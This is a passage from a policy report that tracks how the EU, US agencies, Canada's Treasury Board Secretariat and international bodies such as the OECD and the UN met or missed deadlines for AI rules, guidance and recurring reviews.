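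The two designs might well have led to the same start date. For the rules to apply before the latest date, the Commission would have had to confirm readiness before 2 June 2027. An early start looked unlikely, because only one standard had been published by October 2026 and the guidelines were unfinished.

The condition also had drawbacks that the fixed date avoids. Companies could not have predicted the date and would have had only six months' notice of it, which is little time to redesign a product and renegotiate contracts. Like a company with an event trigger in its framework, the Commission would have judged for itself whether the condition was met, and its own unfinished guidelines would have been part of the evidence. Companies that help to write standards would have had a reason to delay that work, since each month of delay would have postponed their own duties, up to the latest date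 allowed.

A fixed date is easier to plan for and to check, but the original start date was also fixed, and it was postponed six days before it was due. If standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, legislators will again have to choose whether to postpone the rules or apply them without standards, and companies will know that they chose to postpone in 2026.

The European Parliament and Council tried to prevent this by giving the Commission new deadlines. By 1 August 2027 it must publish guidelines on how the Act fits with existing product rules, and by 2 August it must specify where those rules make some of the Act's requirements unnecessary. Both deadlines fall a year before the duties for AI in products start. Guidance on how developers should monitor their systems after sale is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for the listed uses take effect on 2 December.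 If that guidance were as late as the draft on high-risk systems, it would appear on 17 December, 15 days after those rules take effect.

For the standards and the high-risk guidelines, the legislators wrote only a recital saying that the Commission should ensure support is in place "in due time". The Commission appears to be using the extra months. In November 2026 it published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out, more than a year before that duty begins. But the Omnibus includes no fallback that takes effect automatically if the standards and guidelines are late again. The legislators could have let companies rely on the May 2026 draft guidelines until the Commission adopted a final version. Companies would then have had a text to follow even if the Commission was late, and its lateness would have been a much weaker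 argument for another postponement.

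## United States: deadlines set by executive orders and statutes

In the United States, most deadlines for federal work on AI come from executive orders, the president's instructions to departments and agencies, whereas the EU wrote its officials' deadlines into the AI Act. The deadlines in an order are usually set as a number of days from its signing, so outsiders can work out most of the due dates as soon as the order is published. An order might give the budget office 60 days to rewrite its guidance, a department 90 or 180 days to produce a report, and a technical agency 270 days to draw up guidelines.

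People outside the government can do very little if an agency misses a deadline set by an executive order. These orders normally end with a clause stating that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court against the government. The president can press or dismiss a slow official, but can also let the date pass or cancel the order. Congress also sets deadlines in statutes, which a president cannot cancel and courts sometimes enforce.

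### How agencies carried out the first AI orders

The best early measurement is *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, by Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023). It checked what agencies had done to carry out two executive orders from Donald Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The first order, from February 2019, promoted AI research and directed agencies to plan how they would regulate AI. The second, from December 2020, covered the government's own use of AI. The Act was meant to give agencies guidance and specialist staff.

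The researchers read the three texts line by line and listed every instruction to a federal body, such as "shall publish" or "shall review". They found 45 requirements, excluding one that was not yet due. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had carried out each requirement, and they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous.

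The researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements as done. The detailed results are worse than that figure suggests, with about 27% done, 16% not done by the deadline, and 58% that the researchers could not determine either way. The paper puts the number done at 11, but its percentages imply 12, and the column headings of its summary table appear to be swapped. Most of the requirements would therefore score "cannot be verified", like OpenAI's yearly review.

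Agencies did worst on the Act, missing all four of its deadlines. The government's personnel office was supposed to plan a job category for AI specialists by May 2021. By July 2022, it was supposed to create the category and estimate how many of these specialists each agency needed. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was supposed to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021. Agencies completed more of the tasks with deadlines in the two orders, though often late. OMB published a memorandum on how to regulate AI about 16 months after its due date, and a report on cloud computing for AI research was about as late.

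Agencies also complied poorly with requirements that applied to many of them at once. Under the 2019 order, agencies with regulatory powers had until May 2021 to publish plans for regulating AI. Of the 41 agencies that the researchers thought were probably covered, five had published one by November 2022. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the health department listed 11 relevant statutes and four regulatory actions it planned.

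The 2020 order required a yearly public inventory of each agency's uses of AI, and 168 of 220 agencies had none. Many of them may not have used AI, and the order didn't make clear whether agencies without AI had to say so. But of 49 bodies that an earlier study had found using AI, 23 had no inventory. The published inventories also had gaps. For example, Customs and Border Protection left out its facial recognition system for travellers, although it had a dedicated website about the system.

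Lawrence and colleagues attribute most of this to too few staff, too little expertise and no committed leadership. In 2020, less than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government, while 60% went into industry. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), an earlier summary of the study by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, refers to a "leadership vacuum". The instructions were also vague. Neither order listed the agencies it covered, and when the researchers asked a member of the committee responsible for the 2019 order, they got no answer. There was no complete official record of what agencies had done, so anyone who wanted to know had to repeat the researchers' search.

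Lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation, because an agency needs little expertise to post a page stating that it has no AI to report. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, posted an inventory or an explanation. The Seoul trackers got a weaker response from companies. However, all but one of the agencies known to have published an inventory after the study are subject to a law that gives OMB more authority over their finances, so pressure from the White House may have mattered more than embarrassment. The researchers also suggest that agencies may not have tried very hard to follow an order that a president issued weeks before leaving office.

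### Three later orders

The table lists the main tasks with deadlines from three orders signed between October 2023 and December 2025. It also includes one recurring task that ended early because the first order was revoked.

| Task | Who owed it | Due | Delivered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2023 order** | | | | |
| Guidance on agencies' use of AI | OMB | 28 March 2024 | 28 March 2024 | Met |
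| Guidelines on the risks of generative AI | NIST | 26 July 2024 | 26 July 2024 | Met |
| Second yearly assessment of AI risks to critical infrastructure | Several agencies | About 28 January 2025 | Order revoked on 20 January 2025 | None, no longer owed |
| **January 2025 order** | | | | |
| Revised guidance on using and buying AI | OMB | 24 March 2025 | 3 April 2025 | Met late, lag 10 days |
| AI action plan | White House advisers | 22 July 2025 | Published 23 July 2025 | Met, or late by 1 day |
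| **December 2025 order** | | | | |
| Task force to challenge state AI laws | Justice Department | 10 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 | Met |
| List of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Not by 24 April 2026 | Not met, then 44 days overdue |
| Notice tying broadband money to state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Not by 29 September 2026 | Not met, then 202 days overdue |
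| Policy statement on state laws and AI outputs | Federal Trade Commission | 11 March 2026 | Proposal on 1 July 2026 | Not met in full |

### The October 2023 order and its revocation

President Biden's order on safe AI contained more than a hundred tasks for its first year. The White House published progress reports in January, April, July and October 2024, and each time it announced that agencies had completed every task due by then on time. If accurate, that would be a very large improvement on the record Lawrence and colleagues had found two years earlier.

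Outsiders could confirm part of it. OMB issued its guidance exactly 150 days after the order, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department, published its generative AI guidelines exactly 270 days after. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, checked 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements and reported in September 2024 that the responsible bodies had carried out all of them.

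Other tasks produced nothing that outsiders could check. In January 2024, the White House reported that nine agencies had sent the Department of Homeland Security their assessments of how AI could endanger critical infrastructure. The agencies didn't publish the assessments, so the public had to rely on the White House's account of their timing and content. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined two duties that were easier to observe, appointing a chief AI officer at each agency and publishing a plan for following OMB's guidance. It scored the plans against indicators taken from OMB's template, and it still emphasised the need for senior leadership.

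OMB's guidance also served as the memorandum that the AI in Government Act had required by October 2021, so it was about 29 months late under the statute but exactly on time under the executive order. ChatGPT's release in the meantime made AI a higher priority, which must explain some of the difference. But OMB had already missed the statutory deadline by more than a year when ChatGPT appeared, and it finished the guidance within five months of the president asking for it.

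President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which cancelled every task that was not yet due. For instance, agencies had to repeat the infrastructure assessments at least once a year, so the second round was due around 28 January. The revocation removed that deadline eight days before it arrived, so the agencies did not miss it. Cancelled reviews are also harder to notice than missed deadlines, because nobody has to announce which reviews will no longer happen.

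The revocation did not immediately undo completed work. OMB's guidance stayed in force until OMB replaced it in April. But three days after the revocation, a new order required officials to review everything done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

Duties that Congress had put into law remained in force after the change of president. By 2023, these included the AI inventories. According to Digital Government Hub (2026), a Brookings Institution study found that the number of publicly reported AI uses rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 across 41 agencies. Much of the rise presumably reflects greater use of AI rather than better reporting, and the study found implementation highly uneven. The AI in Government Act also requires OMB to update its guidance at least every two years for a decade. The first update was due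 by 28 March 2026, and OMB issued it almost a year early because a new president wanted different rules.

An executive order gets quicker results than a statute if the president cares about it, but a review meant to recur for ten years is more likely to continue if a statute requires it.

### The January 2025 order

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave OMB 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. OMB dated the replacements 3 April, ten days late. The delay had little effect because the old guidance applied in the meantime.

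The 2025 guidance postponed a more important deadline. Under the 2024 guidance, agencies had to put minimum safeguards on AI that affects people's rights or safety by 1 December 2024. The default for missing that date was fairly strict, since agencies had to stop using the AI unless they had an extension or a waiver. The 2025 guidance kept minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses but gave agencies until 3 April 2026. *Emerging Technology*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, explains why such rules affect ordinary people. In healthcare, for example, risk assessments and a way to appeal help determine whether patients encounter AI as a useful tool or as an unaccountable gatekeeper.

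The order also gave three White House advisers 180 days to submit an action plan to the president. The White House published the plan on day 181. Since the deadline was for submission and not publication, the advisers may well have met it.

The AI Action Plan was finished on time, but in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, one contributor complained that it neglected bias in the data used to train AI. The plan was easier to finish on time than a regulation would have been, because it consisted of recommendations that other bodies would have to carry out later.

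### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

The third order went much less well. Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) on 11 December 2025. According to the order, differing state laws make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and some push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws. Other bodies would then use the list to sue states, withhold money from them or write federal rules to override theirs.

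The Justice Department had its task force ready in 29 days, one day early. But *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, noted that the task force had filed no lawsuits by early March, partly because Commerce was expected under the order to identify the laws first.

Commerce did not publish the list on 11 March, when it was due. Six weeks later, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that agencies had neither completed nor announced any of the three tasks due that day. Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*, a law firm's guide to the order, also describes the list as unpublished but allows that Commerce may have done the evaluation privately. The order required publication, so a private evaluation would not be enough. It is unclear whether Commerce published a list later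 in the year. The broadband notice, which was supposed to rely on the list, had still not appeared in late September.

The missing list also kept another deadline from starting. The Federal Communications Commission has to consider a national reporting standard for AI within 90 days after Commerce identifies the state laws. Linking the dates made sense, because the commission needed to know which laws were at issue, but it meant that one department could hold up the rest without anyone else missing a deadline.

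### The broadband notice

In the broadband task, the agency kept postponing its notice without committing to a firm date. The notice was to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for part of a $42 billion programme that pays for internet connections. About $21 billion was left over, which states hoped to spend on things like training and telehealth.

On 6 March, five days before the deadline, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the programme, announced that it needed more time. It cited the large number of comments on how states should use the money and the chance to hear from state officials again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The announcement gave states some warning, but NTIA set no new date, so they couldn't plan around the delay.

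In April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that he expected a plan for the money within two months. In June the head of NTIA promised guidance "this summer". The notice that followed on 3 September directed some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked an adequate connection. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that this was the guidance promised in June, and that other uses would have to wait until NTIA knew what the new round would cost. That round could take up to 277 days, until June 2027.

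NTIA may have meant this all along, but the senators waiting for the remaining guidance evidently hadn't understood it that way. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported on 29 September that six of them, from both parties, had written to demand it. States that have passed no AI law are also waiting for the guidance.

### The Federal Trade Commission's statement

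The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had until 11 March to issue a policy statement explaining when that law overrides state rules that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". In April, an FTC spokesperson told Axios that the statement would come "very soon". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) dates the proposed statement to 1 July, 112 days after the deadline. The FTC (2026) invited comments until 31 July, and no final statement seems to have appeared by early December.

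Asking for comments was sensible for a new legal argument, but the commission could have published its proposal in time for the original deadline. By July, the proposal's main example was also out of date. The proposal criticised Colorado's AI law, the only state law named in the president's order, for pressing companies to alter what their models produce. The news service Stateline reports that the state's legislature had already repealed the disputed provision and rewritten the law.

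The Justice Department supported a lawsuit by xAI against the Colorado law, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, found no indication that the White House had itself taken a state to court over an AI law or withheld money. The story gives little support for the idea that an unpublished list deters states more than a published one because every state has to worry about being on it. States had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, some of them from Republicans, and the sponsor of an Illinois bill on catastrophic risks dismissed the threat.

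### Why some tasks came on time

Making a specific body responsible for each document helped. OMB and the president's advisers were each responsible for a single document and delivered on time or within days. The 2019 order asked every relevant agency for a plan without naming the agencies, and 88% of those it likely covered published no plan. However, Commerce missed the deadline for the list of state laws even though it was clearly responsible for it.

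Whether agencies met their deadlines also depended on the kind of task. An agency can write a memorandum in 90 days, but it can't easily recruit specialists in that time. The personnel office missed its dates for the AI job category and the staffing estimate, both steps towards recruiting them. The attorney general could create the Justice Department's task force with a memo, so that deadline was easy to meet, but two months later the task force had yet to bring a case. Counting met deadlines therefore tends to overstate a government's progress, because the work it can finish in 90 days is often preparation for what it wants to achieve.

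The list of state laws was also a document, but unlike the action plan, it would be used against states. A state on the list could lose money or face a lawsuit, so it would look for any mistake in the department's reasoning. Axios made the same point in the agencies' defence, describing the tasks as tough assignments on a tight timeline that had to stand up in court. The European Commission's high-risk guidelines raised the same difficulty. The White House could reasonably have set a longer deadline for the list when it wrote the order.

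The most important factor seems to have been whether the White House wanted the document at the time. Examples include OMB's guidance and the recommendation to Congress for a national AI law, which the December order requested without setting a deadline. The White House released the recommendation in March, the same month agencies missed all three of the dated tasks. It was a four-page list of priorities that committed nobody to much. By then, White House officials were also calling state legislators to get bills changed, which may have made the list of state laws less urgent. Publishing that list might also have meant naming states run by the president's own party.

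These explanations overlap because presidents tend to give urgent work to their own offices and to ask those offices for documents. A dozen or so tasks are too few to tell which factor mattered most.

### NIST's review of its risk framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that organisations use to identify and manage the risks of AI systems. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 and called it a living document. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) commits the agency to reviewing the content "regularly" to decide whether an update is appropriate. In the same document, NIST also expects to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028.

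That review is not due until 31 December 2028. NIST says on its website that a revised version of the framework "is in progress" but gives no date. No revision seems to have appeared by early December 2026, when version 1.0 was almost four years old. The July 2024 guidelines on generative AI are a companion to the framework and did not change its text.

The revision has political as well as technical origins. The July 2025 action plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST could make those deletions quickly and issue version 1.1, but that would not replace the review it expects to hold by 2028. For the new version to count as that review, NIST will need to ask the organisations that use the framework what has and hasn't helped them, and publish their answers.

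## Canada's directive on automated decisions: a rule with a built-in review cycle

Canada has had a rule on its government's use of AI since 2019, and the rule includes a schedule for its own review. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that federal departments use to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a benefit, who may enter the country or who gets a public service job. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019) announced the directive's launch on 4 March 2019. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run.

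Before a department puts such a system into use, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire used to assign the system one of four impact levels. Stricter duties apply at the higher levels. At the top two, for instance, a person must make the final decision. The directive covers simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning.

The Secretariat reviews the directive and writes the amendments, and its top official approves them. It can therefore change its review deadline without going to a legislature, much as a company can.

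### From six months to two years

The Secretariat's March 2021 version of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* provides for "an automatic review process planned every 6 months", counted from 1 April 2019, when the directive took effect. Reviews were therefore due every October and April. Although the process is called "automatic", nothing happens if the Secretariat skips a review. The clause also leaves open who must do the review and whether it must start or finish within the six months.

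On 25 April 2023 the Secretariat lengthened the interval between reviews from six months to two years. It also allowed the Chief Information Officer, its senior official for government technology, to call extra reviews. By then eight reviews had fallen due and the Secretariat had completed three, including the one that produced the change. The score for the old interval is "rescheduled after the date".

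The table pairs the first three reviews with the first three due dates under the six-month clause. The fourth review's two-year period starts from the 2023 amendments.

| Review | Started | Due | Result published | Lag | What changed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apparently by September 2019 | 1 October 2019 | 29 March 2021 | 545 days | Clearer requirements, stronger rules on transparency and quality |
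| Second | 2021–22 | 1 April 2020 | 2021–22 | Roughly one to two years | Nothing, but it led to guidelines on interpreting the text |
| Third | By April 2022 | 1 October 2020 | 25 April 2023 | 936 days | Coverage of decisions about federal employees, bias tests for models, earlier publication of assessments, the two-year interval |
| Fourth | Summer 2024 | 25 April 2025 | June 2025 | 37 to 66 days | A second reporting duty, approval of updated assessments, monitoring for effects on human rights |

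All four reviews count as "met late" if the result had to be out by the due date. If a review only had to be under way by then, the first and fourth were on time, though it is uncertain when the first began. Three of the Secretariat's staff, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, wrote in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that the first review's amendments took more than 18 months to finalise, which means work began before October 2019. But the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation slide deck, dates the first review to 2020–21.

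The Secretariat has amended the text about every two years, regardless of the review interval in force. The first amendments came 728 days after the directive took effect, the next 757 days later, and the latest 768 to 797 days after that. The six-month clause may have prompted the second review, which didn't change the text, but it didn't lead to more frequent updates.

### How a review runs

The Secretariat's data and AI policy team leads the reviews and starts each one by deciding what to examine. For the fourth review, it read the research literature and looked at the law and what other governments were doing. The team then drafts recommendations, consults on them, revises them and submits the amendments for approval.

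The third review is the best documented. Bitar and colleagues proposed specific changes to the directive's wording in a spring 2022 report. According to the Secretariat's *Third Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the first round of consultation ran from April to July 2022 and drew mainly on departments that ran automated systems, academics, civil society groups and other governments. A second round, from September to November, added public service unions, industry, international organisations and the watchdogs that report to Parliament. After each round, the team published a summary of the comments and updates to its recommendations.

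The consultation seems to have influenced the recommendations, which grew from ten in the spring report to twelve. The final list included a mandatory analysis of how a system affects different groups of people and questions about its impact on people with disabilities, neither of which appeared in the spring summary of recommendations.

On 28 February 2023 the Secretariat's top official received a briefing note for decision, *Approval of proposed amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The amendments took effect 56 days later. The whole process took about a year, as did the fourth review, so the Secretariat could not have completed a review of this kind every six months unless the reviews overlapped.

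The most important gap the third review closed was in the directive's scope, which had originally covered people who dealt with the government from outside but not its own employees or job applicants. Bitar and colleagues cited press reports that the government had used automated systems to shortlist candidates for executive jobs. Ministers' offices, academics and journalists had objected to the narrow scope since the directive was issued, but the first two reviews left it unchanged, so people whom the software assessed for jobs had to wait four years for protection.

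### A sensible correction or a lower standard

Bitar and colleagues gave four reasons for the longer interval. They argued that departments had adopted automated systems slowly, so six months brought too little new evidence. Frequent changes also made the rules unpredictable for departments and the public. Amendments took so long to approve that they could be out of date by the time they were approved. The reviews also kept the team constantly in "review mode", sometimes with two reviews under way at once, which left less time to help departments follow the rules.

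The first reason, slow adoption, is the weakest. The evidence for it was that departments had published only five impact assessments in three years. But the same report suggests that many departments may not have known about the directive, in which case the low count may reflect poor compliance as much as slow adoption. The argument also became weaker when ChatGPT appeared between the report and the amendments. The Secretariat ended up moving to a slower schedule just as government interest in AI was about to grow.

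The delay in approving amendments isn't clearly a reason to review the directive less often either, since the Secretariat could have tried to speed up approval. It apparently tried to in the third review, when consultation took most of the year.

The argument about staff time is better, and later events partly support it. In the notice *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), the Chief Information Officer promised that her office would develop guidance with departments "over the coming months". No review was under way until summer 2024, so the team had time to do this. They published the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) on 24 June 2024 and the *Guide to peer review of automated decision systems* (2025) on 6 January 2025. They also produced a guide to the impact assessment.

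The guidance was still slow. Existing systems had to meet the new requirements by 25 April 2024, including the one to publish an expert review or a summary of it. The scope guide came 60 days after that date and the peer review guide 256 days after. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because guidance was late, whereas the Secretariat kept its date and left departments to interpret the rules themselves. The Secretariat did not miss a deadline for the guides, because "over the coming months" did not set one.

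On balance, the longer interval looks like a sensible correction. The Secretariat had never come close to the six-month schedule, and the new clause matches what it was already doing. It also published its reasons and put the change out for consultation a year before making it. But it had already missed several deadlines when it proposed the change, so it was relaxing a standard it had failed to meet. Anthropic had also missed a deadline before it lengthened its test interval, and it gave a similar argument about quality.

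A full review with two rounds of consultation is too much work to do every six months, but a short check is not. The team could have kept part of the old standard by publishing a page each year listing new kinds of system, problems that departments had reported and whether any of them needed urgent action. The Chief Information Officer can call extra reviews, which are meant to deal with urgent problems, but this depends on someone noticing the problems, and the deck for the fourth review lists no extra reviews. For generative AI, the government instead issued a separate guide in September 2023, which was quicker than amending the directive.

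The fourth review suggests that the Secretariat takes the longer interval more seriously than it took the shorter one. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on a government wiki, set out a plan to close the consultation on 8 January 2025 and publish the update in "late spring". The Secretariat published it in June, about when it had planned to. The planned date was already more than two years after the 2023 amendments, so the Secretariat evidently did not read the clause as a deadline for publishing the result. IAB Canada, a trade body for digital advertising, told its members in *Policy Summer Reading List* that the update might be an early sign of rules for private companies.

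Having a team whose job included the reviews probably helped. The reviews continued through the pandemic, when many departments moved staff to emergency work, even though nobody outside the Secretariat could have forced it to do them. Publishing the findings may have helped too, but the evidence is weaker. The Secretariat published far more about the third and fourth reviews than about the second, and the fourth came much closer to its due date. However, the fourth also had four times as long.

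### Whether departments publish what they owe

The 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* made it easier to check whether departments meet two of their several publication duties. Departments must now publish the impact assessment before a system goes into use and, for all but the lowest-impact systems, the findings of an expert review by then too. The earlier text required departments to complete the assessment before use but set no date for publishing it, so a department could run a system for years before the public saw its assessment.

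As far as outsiders can see, the record on these duties is poor. Departments had published five assessments by spring 2022. That could mean anything from full compliance to serious failure, because the rules applied only to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and nobody had published a list of those systems. The Secretariat expected the number of published assessments to rise. It had not disciplined anyone under the directive, although the possible consequences range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals.

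Departments have published more assessments since. The Open Government Portal includes assessments of a mental health benefit for veterans and of the software that recognised proof of vaccination in ArriveCAN, an app for travellers. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, also names the federal police and the employment and transport departments among the bodies that have used the process. These examples show that several large departments know about the rule, but not how many systems still lack an assessment. Compliance scores for the government as a whole "cannot be verified".

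Departments have had even less help with their duty to report results. They must publish information on how effective and efficient each system is, which should help the public judge whether automation was worthwhile. When the Secretariat consulted on the fourth review in the winter of 2024–25, more than five years after the directive took effect, it still listed guidance on this duty as "upcoming". Departments that wanted to comply had to decide for themselves what to measure and how much to disclose.

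The first topic in the Secretariat's deck for the fourth review was how to "increase and verify" compliance. The Secretariat proposed that a senior official sign a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before the system goes into use. The Secretariat would then publish a yearly summary of what departments had reported. It also wanted to drop the duty to release government-owned source code, because no other federal rule still required this.

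The amended directive seems to include at least part of the compliance plan. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page updated in October 2025, refers to a second reporting duty under the same clause number as the signed summary in the draft. It is less clear whether the yearly summary was kept. If it was, it could become a useful public tracker, provided that the Secretariat also counts the systems that should have been reported. Without that number, readers could not tell how many systems were missing from a list of signed summaries, which was also the problem with the five assessments in 2022.

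The summaries could also be awkward for the officials who sign them. A department that never completed an assessment can blame confusion about the rules, but an assistant deputy minister who has confirmed that a system complies is personally on record. The check is still internal, and it won't catch a department that wrongly decides its software falls outside the directive.

The team that checks compliance and runs the reviews may soon move to a new body. In September 2026 the government announced Digital Transformation Canada, which Kervin (2026), in *Ottawa puts federal tech delivery under one roof*, describes as a merger of federal technology functions. According to the announcement quoted in *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026), it will take over "selected functions" from the Secretariat, but that description doesn't specify whether they include AI policy. The Secretariat's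 draft, *Text changes to the Directive*, kept the two-year interval between reviews. If the final version did too, the fifth review is due by June 2027. A review takes about a year, so the responsible body would need to have started by the summer of 2026 to publish comfortably on time. If it hasn't started, it would need to do so soon to publish only a few months late.

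## Safety institutes and international bodies: recurring reports and reviews

The officials who review Canada's directive can also amend it, but international bodies and national AI safety institutes (government offices that test advanced models) mostly have no rules of their own to amend. They publish evidence for people who make rules, so their reports need to come out before rule-makers decide and while the findings still describe current models.

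Three of these publications have had a deadline, and all three met it. The UK and US institutes have published a lot, but neither seems to have promised the public a regular report.

| Publication | What was due | What appeared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD report on its AI Principles | By 22 May 2024 | 24 April 2024 | Met, 28 days early |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | Early 2026, before the India summit opened on 16 February | 3 February 2026 | Met, 13 days before the summit |
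| UN scientific panel's first yearly report | For a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 | "Preliminary Report" on 1 July 2026 | Met, 5 days before the meeting |
| More interim updates to the International AI Safety Report | No date set | Apparently none since November 2025 | None, nothing was due |
| UK Frontier AI Trends Report, second edition | No date set | Apparently nothing by early December 2026 | None, nothing was due |
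| Regular report by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Apparently no promise | Occasional publications | None, nothing was due |

### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) traces its series to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present requested it. The reports summarise what researchers know about the abilities and dangers of general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but independent experts decide the content. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the work. The first edition came out on 29 January 2025, 12 days before the Paris summit.

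In October 2025 Bengio announced that the next full report would appear before India's AI summit in early 2026, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates the release to 3 February. That was 370 days after the first edition. Bengio and his co-authors call the report annual, but nobody seems to have set an exact interval, so the five days beyond a year don't make it late.

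The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits two advisers for a planning phase that ran from February to July 2025, so planning began within about a month of the first edition's publication. A think tank briefing, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), puts the finished report at 220 pages and 1,451 references, with more than 100 authors.

As of early December 2026, the organisers don't appear to have announced a date for a third edition. If they kept to the same interval, it would be due in early February 2027. By this point in the previous cycle, the date had been public for weeks, so the lack of an announcement is slight evidence that the third edition will come later than February or not at all. Governments may also see less need for it now that the UN has its own panel, which Bengio co-chairs.

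### The UN panel's "Preliminary Report"

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, a resolution of 26 August 2025, created a scientific panel of 40 members. The panel must write one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for 2026 in Geneva, alongside an existing UN conference.

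The UN then took more than half of the available time to choose the panel. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to propose members "in a time-bound manner" but gave no date. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied, and the General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. The panel first met on 3 March, 189 days after the resolution, and published its report 120 days later, with figures that ran only to May. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, told reporters that the members had written the report in "about a month and a half", according to a United Nations transcript.

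According to the FAQ from before the launch, the panel would deliver an "inaugural annual report". The panel delivered a "Preliminary Report", and the United Nations (2026) announced that the "first comprehensive report" would follow in 2027. Secretary-General António Guterres called the preliminary report a "down payment". IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN meetings, confirms that the panel presented its findings in Geneva.

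The score is still "met" because the resolution asked for a summary of existing research and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced one. It presents findings in seven areas, from economics to child safety, and lists questions that science can't yet answer. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, describes the 2027 report as the panel's "next annual report", which implies that the July text was the first. If the deadline applied to the comprehensive version, the UN would be about ten months late, since the next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

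The haste probably affected the content. Ressa said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". With more time, the members might have agreed on more. They wrote the report in six weeks because nobody had set a date for the step before it. The panel won't have that problem in 2027, and it will have a strong reason to do well because the General Assembly may decide that year whether and how the panel continues.

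### The OECD's five-year report

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019. The Principles, which are not legally binding, were the first AI standard agreed between governments. The Council, the OECD's governing body, told its digital policy committee to report on how governments were applying them "no later than five years following its adoption".

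The OECD (2024) report is dated 24 April 2024, and the Council adopted a revised text at a meeting of ministers on 3 May. The OECD therefore finished both the review and the update 19 days before the review was due.

Since 2020 the OECD had invited governments to report their AI policies twice a year, and it had written interim reports in 2021 and 2023, so in the final months its committee needed only a short questionnaire to fill the gaps. This preparation also led to an early correction to the definition of an "AI system", which OECD background notes connect with the coming five-year report. The Council changed the definition in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate content. By the time of the April report, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention had both taken up the new definition, which would have come too late for them if the OECD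 had waited for the full review.

The report found the Principles "fit for purpose overall" and recommended updates. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as revised, calls for ways to safely override, repair or shut down a system that behaves undesirably. It also covers deliberate misuse, misinformation and environmental sustainability.

The report was weaker as a check on whether the Principles work. Its main evidence was a database of 850 policy initiatives that participating governments had reported themselves. The database shows that the governments were active, but not that AI became safer. Some of these governments replied that the Principles were hard to turn into practical measures. The committee responsible for the Principles also wrote the assessment.

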